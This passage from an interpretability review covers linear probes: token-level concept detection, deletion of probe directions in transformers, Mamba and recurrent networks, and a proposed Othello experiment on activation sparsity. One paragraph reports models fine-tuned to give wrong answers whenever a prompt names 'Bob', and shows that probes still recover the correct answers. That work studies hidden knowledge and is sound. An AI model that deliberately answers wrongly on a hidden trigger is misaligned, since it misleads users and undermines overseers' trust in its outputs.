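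Related concepts can cause the same ambiguity in language models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) examined arithmetic in three models and found that 1,445 of 1,620 candidate cases were decodable. But most pairs of concepts shared directions more than chance would predict, partly because their values depended on the same digits.

### Concepts that are readable at only a few tokens

A transformer has an activation vector for every token of a text or patch of an image, so the experimenter must also choose which of these vectors to read. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored each token or patch by the dot product of its activation vector with a concept's direction. They tested CLIP on images, Qwen3-Embedding-4B on text, and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct on both, using data labeled to show where each concept appears.

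Most scores were ambiguous. In one image dataset, only about 40% of the tokens inside a concept's region scored above the 98th percentile of unrelated tokens, even at the best layer. The highest scores were more reliable. Goldberg and colleagues flagged an input when its highest token score passed a threshold, and compared this method with other ways of combining the scores. The table gives F1 for linear probes in the Llama model.

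| Dataset | Last token | Average of tokens | Asking the model | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| PERSUADE (text) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Goldberg and colleagues report similar gains in the other models. Detection worked best when only the top 5–10% of scores from inside the concept passed the threshold. The threshold has to be this high partly because the rule uses only the highest token score in each image. If an image had 100 independent tokens unrelated to the concept, at least one would exceed the 98th percentile 87% of the time. Moderate scores might still be useful to a rule that combines many tokens.

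Their explanation is that some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, widen the gaps between high scores. In the simplified model, a token's score sᵢ becomes

sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ,

where λ sets the strength of the update and the attention weights αᵢⱼ are proportional to e^(γsᵢsⱼ) and add up to 1. Take ten tokens with scores of 1, 0.5 and eight zeros, and let λ = 1 and γ = 2. The scores become about 1.48, 0.79 and 0.15. The upper gap grows from 0.5 to 0.70 and the lower one to 0.64, so the strongest token pulls away. After many repetitions, the relative differences among high scores shrink again.

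This kind of sparsity concerns how few tokens the concept can be read from, and it does not require sparse activations. In the four-unit layer from the beginning, the vector (1, −1, 1, −1) gave a strong reading for feature B. If one token in 50 has this vector and the others have equally dense vectors perpendicular to B, the list of scores is sparse even though every activation vector is dense. For directions taken from sparse autoencoders, changing the share of scores that passed the threshold made little difference.

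A comparison of architectures should use the same reading rule for each one. The proposed explanation requires attention, which all three models in this study use, so the result may not extend to purely recurrent networks.

### Removing what the probe found

A common causal test deletes a probe's direction from the activations and checks whether the network's performance falls. Jiang applied it to small transformers, two versions of Mamba, and two common types of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs. The tasks included tracking parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd) and the current depth of nested brackets.

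Deleting one direction did not remove the information. When Jiang fitted a new probe to the edited activations, it was as accurate as the original in every case checked. The simplest explanation is that the layer stores the information more than once. For example, if a layer stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the original probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy leaves (0, y). A new probe can still read the second copy. Whether the network's performance falls depends on which copy the network uses.

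Jiang then repeatedly deleted directions, as in amnesic probing, and compared the loss in task accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. The table gives the share of above-chance task accuracy that each network lost. For parity, Jiang kept deleting directions until probe accuracy fell to chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone.

| Network | Brackets: 32 probe directions | Brackets: 32 random | Parity: probe directions | Parity: equally many random |
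|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 82.9% | 3.8% | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Mamba | 56.4% | 3.2% | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Mamba-2 | 67.2% | 1.0% | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| LSTM | 57.1% | 28.1% | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| GRU | 72.6% | 14.0% | 77.9% | 2.4% |

The networks depended on the directions that probes could read. In the main analysis, deleting a single direction reduced parity performance by less than 5%, which could have led to the opposite conclusion. The bracket results for LSTMs are less clear, because random deletions also reduced performance considerably.

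One Mamba network still solved parity after 23 deletions, even though a new linear probe then performed no better than chance. The deletions were in the network's last layer, so a non-linear trace may have survived and become readable after normalisation, but Jiang did not establish the cause.

The layer where a probe is most accurate can also differ from the layer where deleting the probe's direction does the most damage. In Pythia-160M, fine-tuned on brackets, these were layers 11 and 7, respectively. In Mamba-130M, they were layers 23 and 19. Probing each architecture only at its most accurate layer could therefore miss the layer where changing the concept matters most.

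### The same probes on transformers and recurrent networks

Linear probes often work in both Mamba and transformers. In Jiang's four-layer models, they were over 99% accurate on both tasks at the best layers of each architecture, where adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by at most 0.75 percentage points. On brackets, the hidden layer raised accuracy by about 6 points in Mamba's first layer, which suggests that the information was stored in a partly non-linear form there and became linear in later layers. Which architecture became readable at an earlier layer depended on the task. On brackets, probe accuracy was at ceiling from the transformer's first layer but rose gradually across Mamba's layers.

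Paulo and colleagues compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. They fine-tuned both to give wrong answers when a prompt mentioned "Bob" and correct ones when it mentioned "Alice". They then trained separate linear probes for each network on easy "Alice" questions. In both networks, the probes recovered the correct answers to hard "Bob" questions with an AUC above 0.7.

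Hoang and colleagues found larger differences. They asked models to retrieve a value from a list of 35 key-value pairs, or an answer from one of 13 documents, and probed the last token for the location of the relevant item. The table shows average accuracy at each model's best layer.

| Architecture | Models | Key-value pairs | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 5 | 94.2% | 68.2% |
| State-space and similar recurrent models | 9 | 65.0% | 43.1% |
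| Hybrids | 6 | 99.0% | 60.1% |
| Guessing | – | 9.1% | 14.3% |

The closest comparison is between Mamba2-2.7B and a version with some attention layers, trained on the same collection of text. The best key-value accuracy was 79.8% for the purely recurrent model and 99.9% for the version with attention. The recurrent model may have stored the location non-linearly, but it may also never have brought that information to the last token, or may have kept it in its recurrent state, which these probes did not read. Hoang and colleagues say that isolating the effect of architecture would require training models with the same data and size.

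*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) matched sparse autoencoder features between the two architectures, without predefining concepts, and identified only 0.02% of features as diverging. This suggests that the networks learn similar features, but probes for a chosen concept may still work better on one architecture than the other. The small GRUs with onion representations remain a clear case where ordinary linear probes did not transfer.

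### A decisive experiment

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of activation sparsity, because the architectures differ in too many other ways. A better test would be to train one architecture at several levels of sparsity. Othello is a good setting because a program can label every square and small transformers learn the rules well. Chess could come next, with probes for concepts such as check.

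The networks would have the same width and depth and train on the same games. A top-k rule would keep 50%, 10%, 3% or 1% of the units in each feed-forward layer active, and ordinary dense networks would serve as a comparison. Researchers would compare the networks when each reaches the same rate of illegal moves, and again at the end of training. Parity performance after deletion varied widely between Jiang's Mamba networks, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. With that much variation, each sparsity level would need about 32 networks for a difference of 20 points to equal two standard errors.

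Researchers should fix the concepts in advance. "Mine or yours" is a positive control, and "black or white" is a useful example of a label that linear probes detect poorly. For each concept, they would train an unpenalised linear probe, an L1-penalised linear probe and a small non-linear probe on the same numbers of examples. They would probe both the sparse units and the residual stream, since information about a concept can bypass the sparse units through a skip connection.

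The controls would include random labels assigned to recurring board patterns, and untrained networks with the same width and share of active units. Half the test positions would come from a different source, such as expert games if training used random games. For the causal test, researchers would change the represented board and check whether the predicted legal moves change to match. They would also delete the readable directions, refit the probe and compare the damage with that from deleting random directions. They should make these edits in the residual stream, because subtracting a direction from a sparse layer would activate units that are normally zero.

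| Result as activations become sparser | Answer it would support |
|---|---|
| Unpenalised linear probes improve relative to both controls, while non-linear probes stay equally accurate | Training with sparse activations makes concepts more linear |
| Real scores, control scores and untrained scores all rise together | The code makes many labels easier to separate, whatever the network learned |
| Only L1-penalised probes improve | Sparsity concentrates concepts in fewer units |
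| Unpenalised linear probes are accurate at every level | These concepts were already linear, so sparsity is unnecessary |
| Linear probes get worse, but non-linear probes and play do not | Sparsity favours non-linear formats |

The causal tests would also address whether linear probes can decode every concept a network uses. Suppose linear probes for a concept fail at every layer, with every reasonable choice of labels, but editing a specific non-linear format changes the legal moves as predicted. The network would be using a concept that linear probes cannot decode. If the linear probes succeed and editing their directions changes the moves, the assumption that concepts in use are linearly decodable would hold for that concept in that network.
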